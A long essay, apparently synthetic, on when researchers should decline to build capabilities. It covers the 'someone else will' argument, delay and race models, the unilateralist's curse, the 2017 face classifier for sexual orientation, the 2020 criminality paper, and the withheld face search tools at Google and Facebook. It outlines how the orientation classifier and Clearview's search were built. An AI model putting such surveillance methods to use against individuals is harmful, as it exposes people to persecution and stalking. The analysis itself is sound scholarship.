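# When AI Researchers Should Decline to Build a Capability

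## What declining to build means, and the reply that someone else will

Researchers sometimes practice restraint, which means deciding not to build, finish, publish or release something they could, because it may harm others. Nuclear physicists, geneticists and virologists have argued about restraint, mostly when a new result had just made something dangerous feasible. AI researchers now have the same argument about face recognition, weapons and the most capable language models. The usual objection is that restraint is pointless because others will build the thing anyway.

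Suppose a computer scientist has several million photographs of people, with their names, and could spend a few months building a program that names a stranger from one snapshot. The police could use it to identify a lost child, but a violent man could also use it to find a wife who had moved away and changed her name. Naming strangers from photographs is a capability, meaning something a technology can do whatever people use it for, and she can't build a program that is able to identify the child but not the wife.

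She has several options besides a plain yes or no. She can decide not to start the project. She can start it and stop if early tests show that the program works alarmingly well. She can finish the program but withhold the results, the methods or the program itself, which is called a publication hold. She can give it to a few users, such as one missing-persons charity, and watch what they do with it. If she then widens access step by step, that is called staged release. Or she can build a larger product, such as a photo organiser that recognises dogs, landmarks and handwriting, and leave out face recognition.

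These choices differ in what remains afterwards. A project that never starts leaves nothing to steal and doesn't show anyone else that the capability is possible, but the researcher is left unsure whether the danger was real. If she builds it and withholds publication, a working program exists, and the few colleagues who know how it works may change jobs. If she gives access only to users she trusts, they may share it with people who are less trustworthy. Leaving an ability out of a model helps only until someone puts it back, which is a serious worry with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

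Researchers, companies, research fields and governments can each decline to build a capability, and the "someone else" who might build it differs in each case. If a researcher at a company declines, her manager can give the job to a colleague. If the company's directors cancel the project, a competitor can still pursue its own. A field can settle on a norm of restraint, a shared expectation that members won't do a certain kind of work, which lasts mainly because people care about their reputations. It can also agree on a moratorium, which stops a defined kind of work for a set time or until conditions are met. But a researcher who doesn't care what the field thinks might do the work anyway. A government can impose a moratorium by law, but only inside its own borders, so a foreign state might step in. A reply to "someone else will" that holds for one of these parties may not hold for another.

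### The replacement argument

The replacement argument is the claim that declining is pointless because someone else will build the same thing anyway. For the woman with the photographs, it needs four premises:

- Other people can build the program.
- At least one of them will.
- They will have it at about the same time as she would have.
- The outcome will be no better for her having stayed out.

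It is often easy to show that others could build a program, but that doesn't show they will. They may share the scruples of the researcher who is hesitating, since they have read the same papers and can picture the same stalker using it. Even if someone else does build it, the delay matters, because a program that arrives three years later may arrive after a privacy law. The outcome also depends on who ends up holding the program and how carefully they built it. A clumsier replacement would produce a worse program and perhaps less harm, but if the replacement is just as able and less careful, the researcher's refusal has made things worse, and the likelihood that someone else will build it is a reason for her to build it herself.

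The difference a researcher makes by declining to build can be calculated as it is in the ethics of careers, by comparing her with her replacement. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week at a charity where the next applicant would have saved nine, so her taking the job saves one extra life a week. He applies the same reasoning to harm. An engineer at a petrochemical company makes other people worse off only if more carbon dioxide is emitted with her in the job than with her replacement. He doesn't extend this reasoning to jobs he calls reprehensible, such as hit man or concentration camp guard, where the reasons against taking part that don't depend on outcomes are typically much stronger.

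The reply that someone else will do the work overlooks where the replacement comes from, as Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* Whoever takes the job leaves or turns down another one, which someone else then fills, and so on. In a field with plenty of qualified people looking for work, the chain presumably ends with someone who would otherwise have had no such work, and the field doesn't shrink. Where only a few hundred people can do the work, the chain ends with a job unfilled, and some project goes slower. That project may be a harmless one, though, rather than the one the researcher declined to join.

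### George the chemist

The best-known version of the problem is in *A critique of utilitarianism* (Williams, 1973). George, a young chemist, is out of work, and his family is suffering for it. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. He opposes such weapons, but he learns that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who will pursue the research in a way that leads to more dangerous weapons.

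The example makes the replacement argument as strong as possible, because the work will continue without George and the results will be worse. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, should tell him to take the job. Williams thought this answer overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what we might have prevented others from doing. A nastier gas made by the other chemist would be the result of that chemist's projects, whereas if George accepts, making weapons becomes his own project. He would then have to treat his opposition to them, a conviction he may have built his life around, as one preference to weigh among everybody's. Williams said George would lose his integrity, in the old sense of being whole.

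On this view, taking part can be wrong even if refusing would not change the outcome. Because the view does not depend on the outcome, facts about rivals cannot refute it, but it also gives George no reason to think that his refusal will spare anyone.

Two years later, Jonathan Glover, who did judge acts by their outcomes, took up the excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975; reprinted in Polish in *Etyka*, 2003). The essay starts with a scientist at a weapons laboratory who admits that it would be better if his country did no such research but adds, truthfully, that someone else would do it if he didn't. Glover worries that this reasoning would excuse too much, because there is always another applicant for the post of hired killer or chief torturer.

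Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't refute the excuse that someone else would do the work. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, explains that the answer depends on how "that" is described. A full description would be something like "taking a weapons job that an equally good chemist would otherwise take", and if everyone in that position took the job, the weapons would be developed just the same.

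Glover puts more weight on side effects. The scientist who refuses can look for useful research, which a less scrupulous applicant might not have bothered to do. Colleagues who respect him may think a little less of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who accepts, planning to work as slowly as he can without being fired, has to keep up a pretence at work, and Glover doubts that people can confine that kind of dishonesty to one part of their lives. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals. His examples are runs on a currency and small political parties that gain or lose momentum, but refusals could work the same way, each one making the next a little easier. Acts of moral independence, he writes, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He concedes that for an obscure scientist with a large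 family and no other prospects, the side effects might favour taking the job.

Members of large teams have a related excuse, that their own share is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story in which a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The following week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead, and each plate holds a hundred beans. No villager could notice the harm done by any one bandit, but the villagers still lose all their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. The same would apply to each engineer on a weapons project with a hundred engineers.

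He gives less weight to fairness, and sees little to complain of when my free ride puts no extra burden on anyone. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, makes the obvious reply that people who care about fairness object to the free ride itself. This matters for norms of restraint because a laboratory that goes ahead while its rivals hold back benefits from their restraint, even if it puts no further burden on them.

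Glover also argues against the view that evil may come into the world, but not through me. He calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's Nobel lecture. Refusing to do wrong when other people suffer as a result looks to him like self-indulgence, and he thinks we can admire someone who refuses without agreeing that refusing was right. He and Williams disagree about this, and no experiment will settle it. Glover's points about side effects are probably more useful to a researcher deciding whether to build something, because they bear on whether the outcome would be the same if someone else did the work.

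### Refusing, or staying in to do less harm

American architects had this argument about prisons. In 2003 Raphael Sperry, the founder of Architects/Designers/Planners for Social Responsibility, launched a campaign against designing them. According to Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023), the counterargument was harm reduction. Its proponents said that the country would go on locking people up, so humane architects should make the buildings less bad, and that if they refused, architects who cared less about human rights would design them. Sperry's side replied that good design is secondary when the people inside shouldn't be there. In 2020 the American Institute of Architects partly adopted the campaign's position by forbidding members to design execution chambers or places for keeping prisoners in long-term isolation.

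The ban covers only a small part of prison design, the part where harm reduction had least to offer. An architect can give an ordinary cell block more daylight, but it is hard to say what a better execution chamber would be, and UN officials regard prolonged solitary confinement as a form of torture. The ban also binds only the institute's members, so a prison authority can still hire an architect from outside it, though no longer with the profession's approval.

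A second case in Prospect is closer to AI. Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT, was working with a team that hoped to improve the algorithms that recommend whether a defendant should stay in jail before trial. Courts already use these tools, so making them fairer is a typical form of harm reduction. After talking with community organisers, Barabas came to think that any model of defendants' behaviour, however fair, would help to keep an unjust system going. The team modelled judges instead, and produced a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty. Refusal here meant applying the same skills to a different target, and it didn't stop anyone else from improving the original algorithms.

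People who join AI companies to make them safer rely on harm reduction too. They argue that an insider can shape the product, and that a leading company can study the newest systems and press for regulation with an authority that outsiders lack. For this to work, the insider needs real influence over what the company builds and has to be better than whoever would otherwise have had the job. Good people also speed up development, and bringing a dangerous system forward by a year is not harm reduction, even if the engineer who does it also makes the system slightly safer.

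### How much delay one withdrawal buys

A simple model puts numbers on the timing premise. Suppose n teams work independently on the same thing, and each has a constant chance of success per unit of time, at a rate of r per year. A team working alone then takes 1/r years on average. With n teams the rates add up to nr, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/(nr). If one team withdraws, the wait becomes 1/((n−1)r). The gap between the two is 1/(n(n−1)r), which shrinks roughly with the square of the number of teams. With r = 0.25, so that a lone team would need four years on average, it comes out like this:

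| Teams at the start | Expected wait | Expected wait after one leaves | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 16 months | 2 years | 8 months |
| 4 | 1 year | 16 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 146 days | 162 days | 16 days |

The average delay of sixteen days is slightly misleading. In a field of ten, the team that leaves would have come first only one time in ten, so nine times out of ten its departure changes nothing. In the tenth case, one of the remaining nine teams succeeds instead, after another 162 days on average. A researcher in a crowded field who declines will therefore probably cause no delay, but might cause one of about five months.

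When several teams withdraw, the total delay is also greater than the sum of the delays each would cause by leaving alone. If five of the ten teams leave, the expected wait doubles from 146 days to 292, a delay of 146 days. Five times the delay from a single departure would be only 81 days. Each departure adds more delay than the one before, and if all ten teams leave, nobody is left to build the capability.

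Several of the model's assumptions are false. It treats all teams as equally good. If one of ten teams instead has a rate of 1.6 a year and the other nine have 0.1 each, the total rate is still 2.5 and the wait at the start is still 146 days, but the strong team's departure causes a delay of about eight and a half months. The model also omits copying. If the other teams learn from the leader's papers and products, its withdrawal slows them too, and the true delay is longer than the formula gives. Copying can also help a newcomer replace the leader quickly. Finally, the model omits responses to a refusal. If one team in a field of four leaves and its reasons persuade a second to leave, the delay is a year instead of four months. An open refusal might equally draw in a rival who sees a gap in the market. I would trust the formula for how delay falls as the number of teams grows, but not for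 the number of days.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone who could build a capability means well, there is reason to expect that someone will build it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who can each take some step alone, and who each want to take it only if it would do good overall. Each estimates the good and the harm with some error. If the step is harmful, most of them will see that and hold back. But it takes only one to go ahead, and that will be whoever underestimates the harm the most.

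If N actors judge independently and each has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose five laboratories each have a 20 per cent chance of misjudging a harmful project as worthwhile. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, which leaves a 67 per cent chance that someone builds it. That chance falls to 59 per cent if one laboratory rules the project out for good, and to 20 per cent if four do.

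The 67 per cent risk depends heavily on the five laboratories making their judgments independently. If they read the same evidence and share the same blind spot, they will tend to be all right or all wrong, and the risk will be closer to 20 per cent than to 67.

The unilateralist's curse lends the replacement argument some support, since it makes it likely that someone will build the capability even if most others decline. But it should also trouble anyone who uses that argument to go ahead, because a laboratory that is keener on a project than all its peers has some evidence that it is the one making the mistake. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious actors should be in a simple case, measuring the project's estimated value in standard deviations of the error in their estimates. A lone actor should proceed on any estimate above zero, but each of two actors should wait for an estimate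 of 0.54, and each of four for an estimate of 1. Few people can do this calculation for a real project, so they also suggest sharing evidence, deferring to existing laws and customs, or holding a vote among those able to act. One of their examples is the geneticists' moratorium of 1974.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" also applies the curse to projects that need everyone's cooperation, where one person's mistaken refusal can spoil the work. A researcher who declines is seldom in that position, because others can usually carry on. The exception is a researcher nobody can replace. Her refusal would stop the work, so she has the most reason to check her judgment against other people's.

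Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not have turned out better if people had always deferred to the group. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes a little too far in treating this as a concession that the historical record doesn't support them. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that lone successes may be easier to remember than lone failures, and listing the successes can't settle the question.

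### When the builders race each other

A race can affect how carefully somebody builds a capability, as well as whether and when they build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, written e, measures how much teams mind losing, from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

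When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where e is its enmity towards the others. The cut also adds ε to the risk that its own project ends in disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or stay at full safety if that value is more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60 per cent.

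More teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more information all raise the risk. If every team can see every other team's skill, the risk for two teams with μ and e at 1 rises from 50 to 67 per cent. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams lower the risk when teams know only their own skill and skill counts for much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

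The model suggests a reason to leave besides delay. If one of the five teams drops out of the no-information race above, the risk falls from 80 to 75 per cent, even though somebody still builds the system. This contradicts the premise that leaving doesn't improve the outcome. But every team in the model has the same motives, so it can't represent the situation that advocates of harm reduction have in mind, in which the careful team leaves and the careless ones stay. Those advocates still have reason to worry, because a careful team that wants to win is under the same pressure to cut corners as everyone else. These results are theoretical, with no data from real laboratories to support them.

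### Whether slowing down is hopeless

Many people who fear AI have accepted a broader version of the replacement argument, that nobody can stop technology from advancing. Grace (2022) disputes this in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, pointing out that people have left many valuable technologies alone or slowed them over safety or ethics, including human cloning. Even where nobody objects, the profit motive can be surprisingly weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing some 300,000 Americans a year.

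Grace also suspects that people tend to treat any force above zero as if it were unlimited. By that reasoning, a pause that can't last forever is worthless, and so is a rule that won't stop every project. The four months in the delay arithmetic are also finite, and whether they are worth having depends on what people do with them.

Coordination can also be more ordinary than a treaty signed by every country. Social norms, for example, keep almost everyone from wearing Victorian dress, including people who think it looks better. Grace lists less dramatic ways of slowing AI than sabotage or world government: researchers can stop advancing it, persuade funders and colleagues to stop, move money towards understanding existing systems, publish less, or agree in advance on conditions for halting a line of work.

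Grace claims only that the first guess about whether people should do any of this ought to be "probably", and that the subject deserves thought. One objection in the essay, from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that a campaign for restraint would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, and let reckless ones build powerful AI first. The penicillin story doesn't answer this objection, because hardly anyone was pursuing that discovery, while several rich companies are already pursuing powerful AI. The social pressure that governed Victorian dress also depended on people seeing what others wore, and a company can train a model in secret.

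## Predicting sexual orientation from faces

In September 2017, two Stanford researchers, Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, made headlines with a study that used a computer to distinguish gay people from straight people by their photographs. They said the capability was dangerous but published the study anyway, in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2018, because they believed that companies and governments could already do the same and that gay people didn't know it. People usually use the replacement argument to excuse building something harmful, but Kosinski and Wang treated building it as a public service. Critics then challenged the study in detail and two graduate students repeated it, so there is a fair amount of evidence about whether Kosinski and Wang were right.

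### How the classifier worked

The project began by accident, according to Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note*, a defence of the study that they were still updating in 2022. They were looking for clues to personality in the backgrounds of profile pictures, which volunteers had submitted with their personality scores, when they noticed that the faces themselves seemed to reveal personality. They wondered how much more a face-recognition program could find.

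Kosinski and Wang collected 35,326 photographs of white Americans from public profiles on a dating site, where users state which sex they are looking for. Software cropped each picture to the face. Then VGG-Face, a neural network that Oxford researchers had trained to recognise celebrities, turned each face into 4,096 numbers. Face recognition systems normally compare such numbers to decide whether two pictures show the same person. Kosinski and Wang compressed them to 500 and fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to estimate the probability that each face belonged to a gay person. They tested the model on people whose pictures they had not used to fit it.

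With one photograph of each person, the program scored 81 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women. With five photographs it scored 91 and 83. Human judges who looked at the same pictures scored 61 and 54.

These percentages measure how often the program ranks a pair of people correctly. Given one gay man and one straight man picked at random, it has an 81 per cent chance of giving the gay man the higher score. Tossing a coin would get half of such pairs right. The figure isn't the share of men in a crowd that the program would label correctly, and the data scientist Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, thought it misleading to call it accuracy.

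To show how the program would perform in a crowd, Kosinski and Wang imagine 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay, with five photographs of each. About seven of every 100 men picked at random would be gay. Among the 100 men the program scores as most likely to be gay, 47 are gay and 53 are straight. Even a perfect program would put 30 straight men in that group, because there are only 70 gay men to find. The top 30 include 23 gay men, and the top ten include nine. Labelling all 1,000 men straight would be correct 93 per cent of the time but would identify none of the gay men.

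The program is therefore much more accurate when it produces a short list than a long one. If police used it to pick ten men to interrogate, nearly all of them would be gay. If they picked 100, they would catch two-thirds of the gay men, but slightly more than half of the 100 would be straight. In a country that punishes homosexuality, those straight men would also be in danger.

### Building in order to warn

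Kosinski and Wang defend the study by pointing out that companies and governments already use face recognition, and they say that some already use tools meant to read personal traits from faces. They argue that the study gave abusers nothing new, because it relied on free software, public pictures and textbook methods. They also argue that gay people and lawmakers mostly didn't know about the risk and deserved a chance to act on it.

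The claim about existing use is well supported for face recognition in general, but much less so for sexual orientation. Kosinski and Wang cite patents and press reports. Howard thought it reasonable to assume that many organisations had done similar projects without publishing them, which is plausible but still an assumption. There is better evidence that other data already exposed people's sexual orientation. A review of research on digital traces, *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found seven studies that inferred sexual orientation, and only one of them used images. The others used data such as friendship networks, Facebook Likes and check-in locations. An abuser with access to someone's social media account therefore gained little from a face classifier. It might have been more useful against someone who had no account, since a street camera can photograph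 anybody.

Howard's evidence supports the claim that the method was not new. It was the first technique in his introductory course, which requires only high-school mathematics, and a trained model took less than 20 seconds to run on a server that rented for 90 cents an hour. But students don't learn from a course which projects will succeed. After September 2017, anyone who wondered whether it was worth trying to identify gay people from their faces had evidence from Stanford that it was. Leuner (2018) reports in *A Replication Study* that the Princeton psychologist Alexander Todorov worried that mere talk of reading faces might encourage repressive governments to try it.

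Kosinski and Wang shared their code and an anonymised version of the data but deliberately didn't name the dating site. This partial publication hold probably did little to stop imitators, who could find a dating site for themselves, but it hindered critics. A blog post about the study, *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones* (2017), called the omission probably the biggest fault in the paper.

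John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, had rebuilt the classifier by November 2018, and Dawei Wang, a doctoral student at Northwestern University, built another a few years later. If two students could do it, so could an intelligence service, and Kosinski and Yilun Wang could not have kept the method scarce by staying silent. Their work shows that other people could build the classifier, which is the first premise of the replacement argument. But both students set out to check a study they had read, so their work doesn't show that anyone would have built the classifier by then without the publicity.

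The case for warning people rests partly on an earlier success. In 2013 Kosinski published a paper showing that Facebook Likes, then public by default, revealed intimate traits. Facebook hid them within weeks, and Howard, too, gives the paper at least part of the credit. Facebook could solve this by changing a setting, but nobody can do the same for faces. Kosinski and Wang concede that few people would cover their faces around other people and that even the best privacy laws won't stop hackers or foreign intelligence services. They conclude that the safety of gay people depends on tolerance and human rights. That may well be true, but a gay man in a hostile country still can't use the warning to protect himself.

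Some of the people Kosinski and Wang meant to warn already knew about the problem. The sociologist Greggor Mattson pointed out that queer artists and organisations, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had been studying it before 2017. He found it patronising for outsiders to issue the warning on their behalf.

The paper also went beyond a warning and offered its results as support for the theory that hormones in the womb shape both sexual orientation and the face. Kosinski and Wang now insist that the study "is not about sexual orientation or its origins", but *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* quotes the paper's claim that its findings "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation". Howard judged the support for the hormone theory far from rigorous. The theory added nothing to the warning, because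 people needed to know that software could expose them whatever the cause, and it gave critics good reason to distrust the rest of the paper.

Stanford's review board approved the study. After the outcry, the American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, rechecked the paperwork and was satisfied, KQED reported. But under US rules, such boards should consider the risks to the people in a study, not the long-range effects of applying its results. The danger that worried Kosinski and Wang was therefore largely outside the board's review.

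### Faces, or the way people photograph them

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, the Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, together with Todorov, proposed a more mundane explanation for the results. They began with the average faces that Kosinski and Wang had published. The average straight woman seemed to be wearing eyeshadow, while the average lesbian did not. The average gay man had traces of glasses.

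They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions online. A crude classifier used one answer to guess which of two women was straight. It chose the one who wore eyeshadow if only one did, guessed at random otherwise, and was right for 63 per cent of pairs. Six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and working outdoors, raised the figure to 70 per cent, almost the same as the program's 71 per cent from a photograph. Height, a physical trait that does differ between the two groups, gave only 51 per cent.

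The angle of the camera can change the apparent shape of a jaw, which grooming can't easily do. Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors suggest that straight men tend to hold the phone slightly low, which enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, and that straight women tend to hold it high. VGG-Face's output is supposed to be unaffected by things like camera angle and expression, but it isn't completely. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, used that output to tell smiling faces from neutral ones with 92 per cent accuracy.

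The critique is stronger for women than for men. The seven questions matched the program's accuracy on pairs of women, where the program was weakest, and the critics gave no such figure for men. They also inferred the camera angles from details such as how dark the nostrils looked in the average faces, rather than measuring them. Even where the questionnaire does as well as the program, the program may rely on different clues.

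Kosinski and Wang reply that the outline of the face alone gave over 70 per cent accuracy for men and over 60 per cent for women, and that the program did about as well on Facebook pictures. Neither point settles much, because the outline also depends on the camera angle, and the gay men in the Facebook test, as Howard noted, had listed a male partner and liked pages such as "I love being gay", so they were hardly typical of men who hide their orientation. Kosinski and Wang argue more convincingly that a program that relied on grooming would threaten privacy just as much as one that relied on bone structure. People make many grooming choices without thinking, and someone who wanted to remove every clue might have to change how he lives.

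Leuner's replication used 20,910 photographs of people from many countries. His version of the program scored 68 per cent for men and 77 per cent for women, whereas the original had scored higher for men. The score for men barely changed when he balanced the groups so that equal numbers of gay and straight men had beards, or did the same for glasses. Camera angle was only weakly linked to orientation. These results count against the critics' main explanations, at least taken one by one. But Leuner also shrank each picture to a grid of 25 coloured squares, in which no facial feature is visible, and a classifier using only the squares still scored 63 per cent for men and 72 per cent for women.

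Most of the gay men and women in Leuner's data came from dating sites that cater only to gay people, while all the straight people came from a general site. Leuner mentions that sites may compress pictures differently. His program may therefore have learned partly to recognise which website a picture came from.

In *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), Wang used pictures of more than 15,000 people, all from one American site. His classifier scored 66 per cent for men and 70 per cent for women. He then covered the middle of each picture with larger and larger rectangles. The scores fell as the faces disappeared, but they stayed above chance even when only a thin border was left, about 3 per cent of the picture. The published version, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), adds that gay men tended to upload brighter photographs, and that three numbers for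 the overall brightness of the red, green and blue in a picture were enough to beat chance.

| What the guess relied on | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| Original study, five photographs | 91% | 83% |
| Human judges in the original study | 61% | 54% |
| Seven survey questions | no figure | 70% |
| Pretoria replication, one photograph | 68% | 77% |
| Pretoria replication, 25 coloured squares | 63% | 72% |
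| Northwestern replication, all of a person's photographs | 66% | 70% |

*Share of pairs, one gay and one straight person, that each method ranked correctly.*

In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman passed on a more serious charge about the original data, from an anonymous reanalysis of the files that Kosinski and Wang had shared. The analysts shuffled the files five million times, repeated the published steps for choosing pictures, and never got the paper's number of gay men or lesbians. When they ran the classifier on reshuffled data, every score was below 57 per cent. Gelman had not checked the work. The shared files contain deliberate noise to protect the people in them, and a mistake in matching faces to labels could also push the scores towards 50. I put more weight on the two replications, which used fresh photographs. They suggest that a program can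 correctly rank about two in three pairs of men from dating pictures, and that the original 81 per cent was somewhat high. Nobody has shown how much of this accuracy comes from the face itself.

### Whether weak science makes it safer

A classifier that can't identify gay people can't expose them, so withholding it protects nobody from exposure. So if this classifier works badly, it is partly right to say that building it did little harm.

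Who is in danger also depends on what explains the scores. If the program relies on grooming, lighting and camera angle, it threatens people who post pictures of themselves, but it should be much less useful on passport photographs or police mugshots, where everyone faces the same camera in the same light. Human judges do no better than chance on pictures taken under such controlled conditions. If the program relies on bone structure, it would work on those pictures too. Kosinski and Wang are right that grooming can reveal people's orientation, but the explanation affects how useful the program would be to a government with a database of identity photographs.

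The data leave out the people these predictions could harm most. These studies used photographs only of people who had made their orientation plain online, on a dating site or on Facebook. A man who hides his orientation because he could go to prison for it probably takes some care over how he looks and may not post pictures at all, so no published accuracy score applies to him.

But an inaccurate classifier can do harm that an accurate one wouldn't. Police who trust it will arrest people it misclassifies, and the accused will find it hard to dispute a computer's score. Leuner adds that the idea of such surveillance is enough to frighten the people it targets. If the science is weak, there is less reason to hold back for fear of exposing people correctly, but the danger of false accusations is as large as before or larger. The case for publishing as a warning is also weaker, because a warning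 that overstates the danger also gives police a reason to believe the method works.

Researchers can't weigh the risks and benefits of a classifier until they know roughly how well it works, which is an argument for small private tests. Kosinski and Wang had their result before they had to decide whether to publish it. They could have published it with more modest claims and no theory of its causes, and their warning would have been just as useful.

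### The criminality paper of 2020

Three years later, other researchers met a much stronger reaction. In May 2020, according to Machine Learning Times, Harrisburg University announced that two professors and a graduate student had written a program that could predict from a picture of someone's face whether they would be a criminal. The university promised "80 percent accuracy" and "no racial bias", and said that the academic publisher Springer Nature would publish the paper.

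According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Race science?* (2020), more than 1,000 researchers published a letter condemning the work on 23 June, and Springer Nature said the same day that it would not publish the work. The letter also asked publishers to reject similar studies in future. It later passed 2,200 signatures, according to International Business Times. The publisher may already have decided before the letter appeared, so it is hard to say how much the signatures mattered.

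The Harrisburg team presented its program as a tool for the police, so it couldn't claim to be warning anyone. One member, a former police officer, wrote that the program would give law enforcement a significant advantage, as MyJoyOnline reported in *Facial recognition to predict criminals sparks row over AI bias*. The team's labels were also worse, because a criminal record depends partly on whom the police stop and whom the courts convict, while users of a dating site say whom they want to meet. Audrey Beard, one of the letter's organisers, told Vice in *Over 1000 AI experts condemn racist algorithms that claim to predict crime* that no such system could be free of racial bias "because criminal justice data is inherently racist". A program trained on these labels could score 80 per cent by learning whom the police tend to arrest.

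The restraint here came from a publisher under pressure from the field, not from the people who built the program. It kept the paper out of a respectable book, but the program still existed, and the university said only that its staff were "updating the paper", according to IFLScience's *Over 1000 experts call out racially biased AI designed to predict crime*. A publisher also can't stop anyone from posting a paper online, as two computer scientists from China had done in 2016 with a claim to recognise criminals from identity photographs with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. But the letter increased the risk to reputation for the next academic tempted to do similar work.

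### What followed

Kosinski went on to publish a similar study in 2021, in which a program judged people's political orientation from their pictures with over 70 per cent accuracy. Nobody seems to have documented a government or company using a face classifier to pick out gay people, but an organisation that did so would have good reason to hide it. The lack of known cases is therefore only mildly reassuring, and it is weak evidence against Howard's guess about private projects.

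Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and the commercial or official use of systems that infer an individual's sexual orientation from biometric data, such as measurements of a face. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so it wouldn't by itself stop a European university from repeating the 2017 study. Kosinski and Wang said they wanted to inform policy, and the ban is the sort of policy they had in mind, but by then lawmakers had many other reasons to worry about biometric surveillance. The ban also has no force in the countries that imprison or execute people for homosexuality, which are outside the Union.

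A law against building a particular classifier may also fail to cover general models that learn to judge faces without being trained specifically to do so. Models that connect images with text learn from huge collections of captioned pictures. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested 43 such models and found that they had picked up human-like first impressions of faces. Those impressions may be wrong, so the study doesn't show whether the models could identify gay people correctly. It does suggest that a developer can build a face-judging program without intending to. Declining would then mean finding the ability in a finished model and removing it, or training the model to refuse when a user uploads a photograph and asks whether the man in it is gay.

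## Face search engines: Google held back, Clearview went ahead

A face search engine uses a photograph of a stranger to find other pictures of that person online, often on pages that give their name. In 2011 Google said it had built a tool for identifying people from a phone picture and had decided not to release it. Facebook later built one too and kept it inside the company. Then Clearview AI, a small start-up, built a search engine covering billions of faces and sold it to American police. A face search can lead a stalker to someone's workplace, whereas the 2017 classifier could only guess a person's sexual orientation.

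### How a face search works

Clearview's system works in four steps, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). First, a program scrapes public web pages, copying every picture that has a face in it, along with the page's title and address. As in the orientation study, a neural network then turns each face into a list of numbers, in this case 512. When a user uploads a photograph, the network converts that face too, and the system looks for similar lists in its database. The user gets the matching pictures, with links to the pages they came from.

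Clearview told the Canadian investigators that it does not hold the names or addresses of the people in its pictures. It has little need for them, because a link in its search results may lead to a person's LinkedIn profile.

### What Google and Facebook kept back

Google's more modest tool would have identified only people who had ticked a box to allow it, the project's director explained in CNN's *Google making app that would identify people's faces*. Google planned it as part of Goggles, an app that could already recognise buildings and paintings. But on 31 May 2011 the company's chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a conference, "We built that technology, and we withheld it." As far as he knew, Google had never done that with anything else. CNN's *Google taking more cautious stance on privacy* (2011) reported his worry that "an evil dictator" could use it against people.

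Schmidt had business reasons as well. Google had recently angered regulators with Buzz, a social network that published lists of its users' email contacts, and CNN attributed the decision on face recognition to fear of another backlash. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, doubted his concern for privacy in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* His motives were probably mixed, which matters because a company that holds back for fear of regulators may change its mind when the fear fades.

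In early 2017, an engineer named Tommer Leyvand wore Facebook's version, a smartphone strapped to the brim of his baseball cap, in a conference room. Two seconds after he turned towards a colleague, a synthetic voice spoke the colleague's name. The *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill, whose work is the main source for this history, describes the scene in *The technology Facebook and Google didn’t dare release*. Only a small group of employees knew about the tool. Facebook was already fighting a class action in Illinois over software that helped users tag friends in photographs, a case that eventually cost it $650 million.

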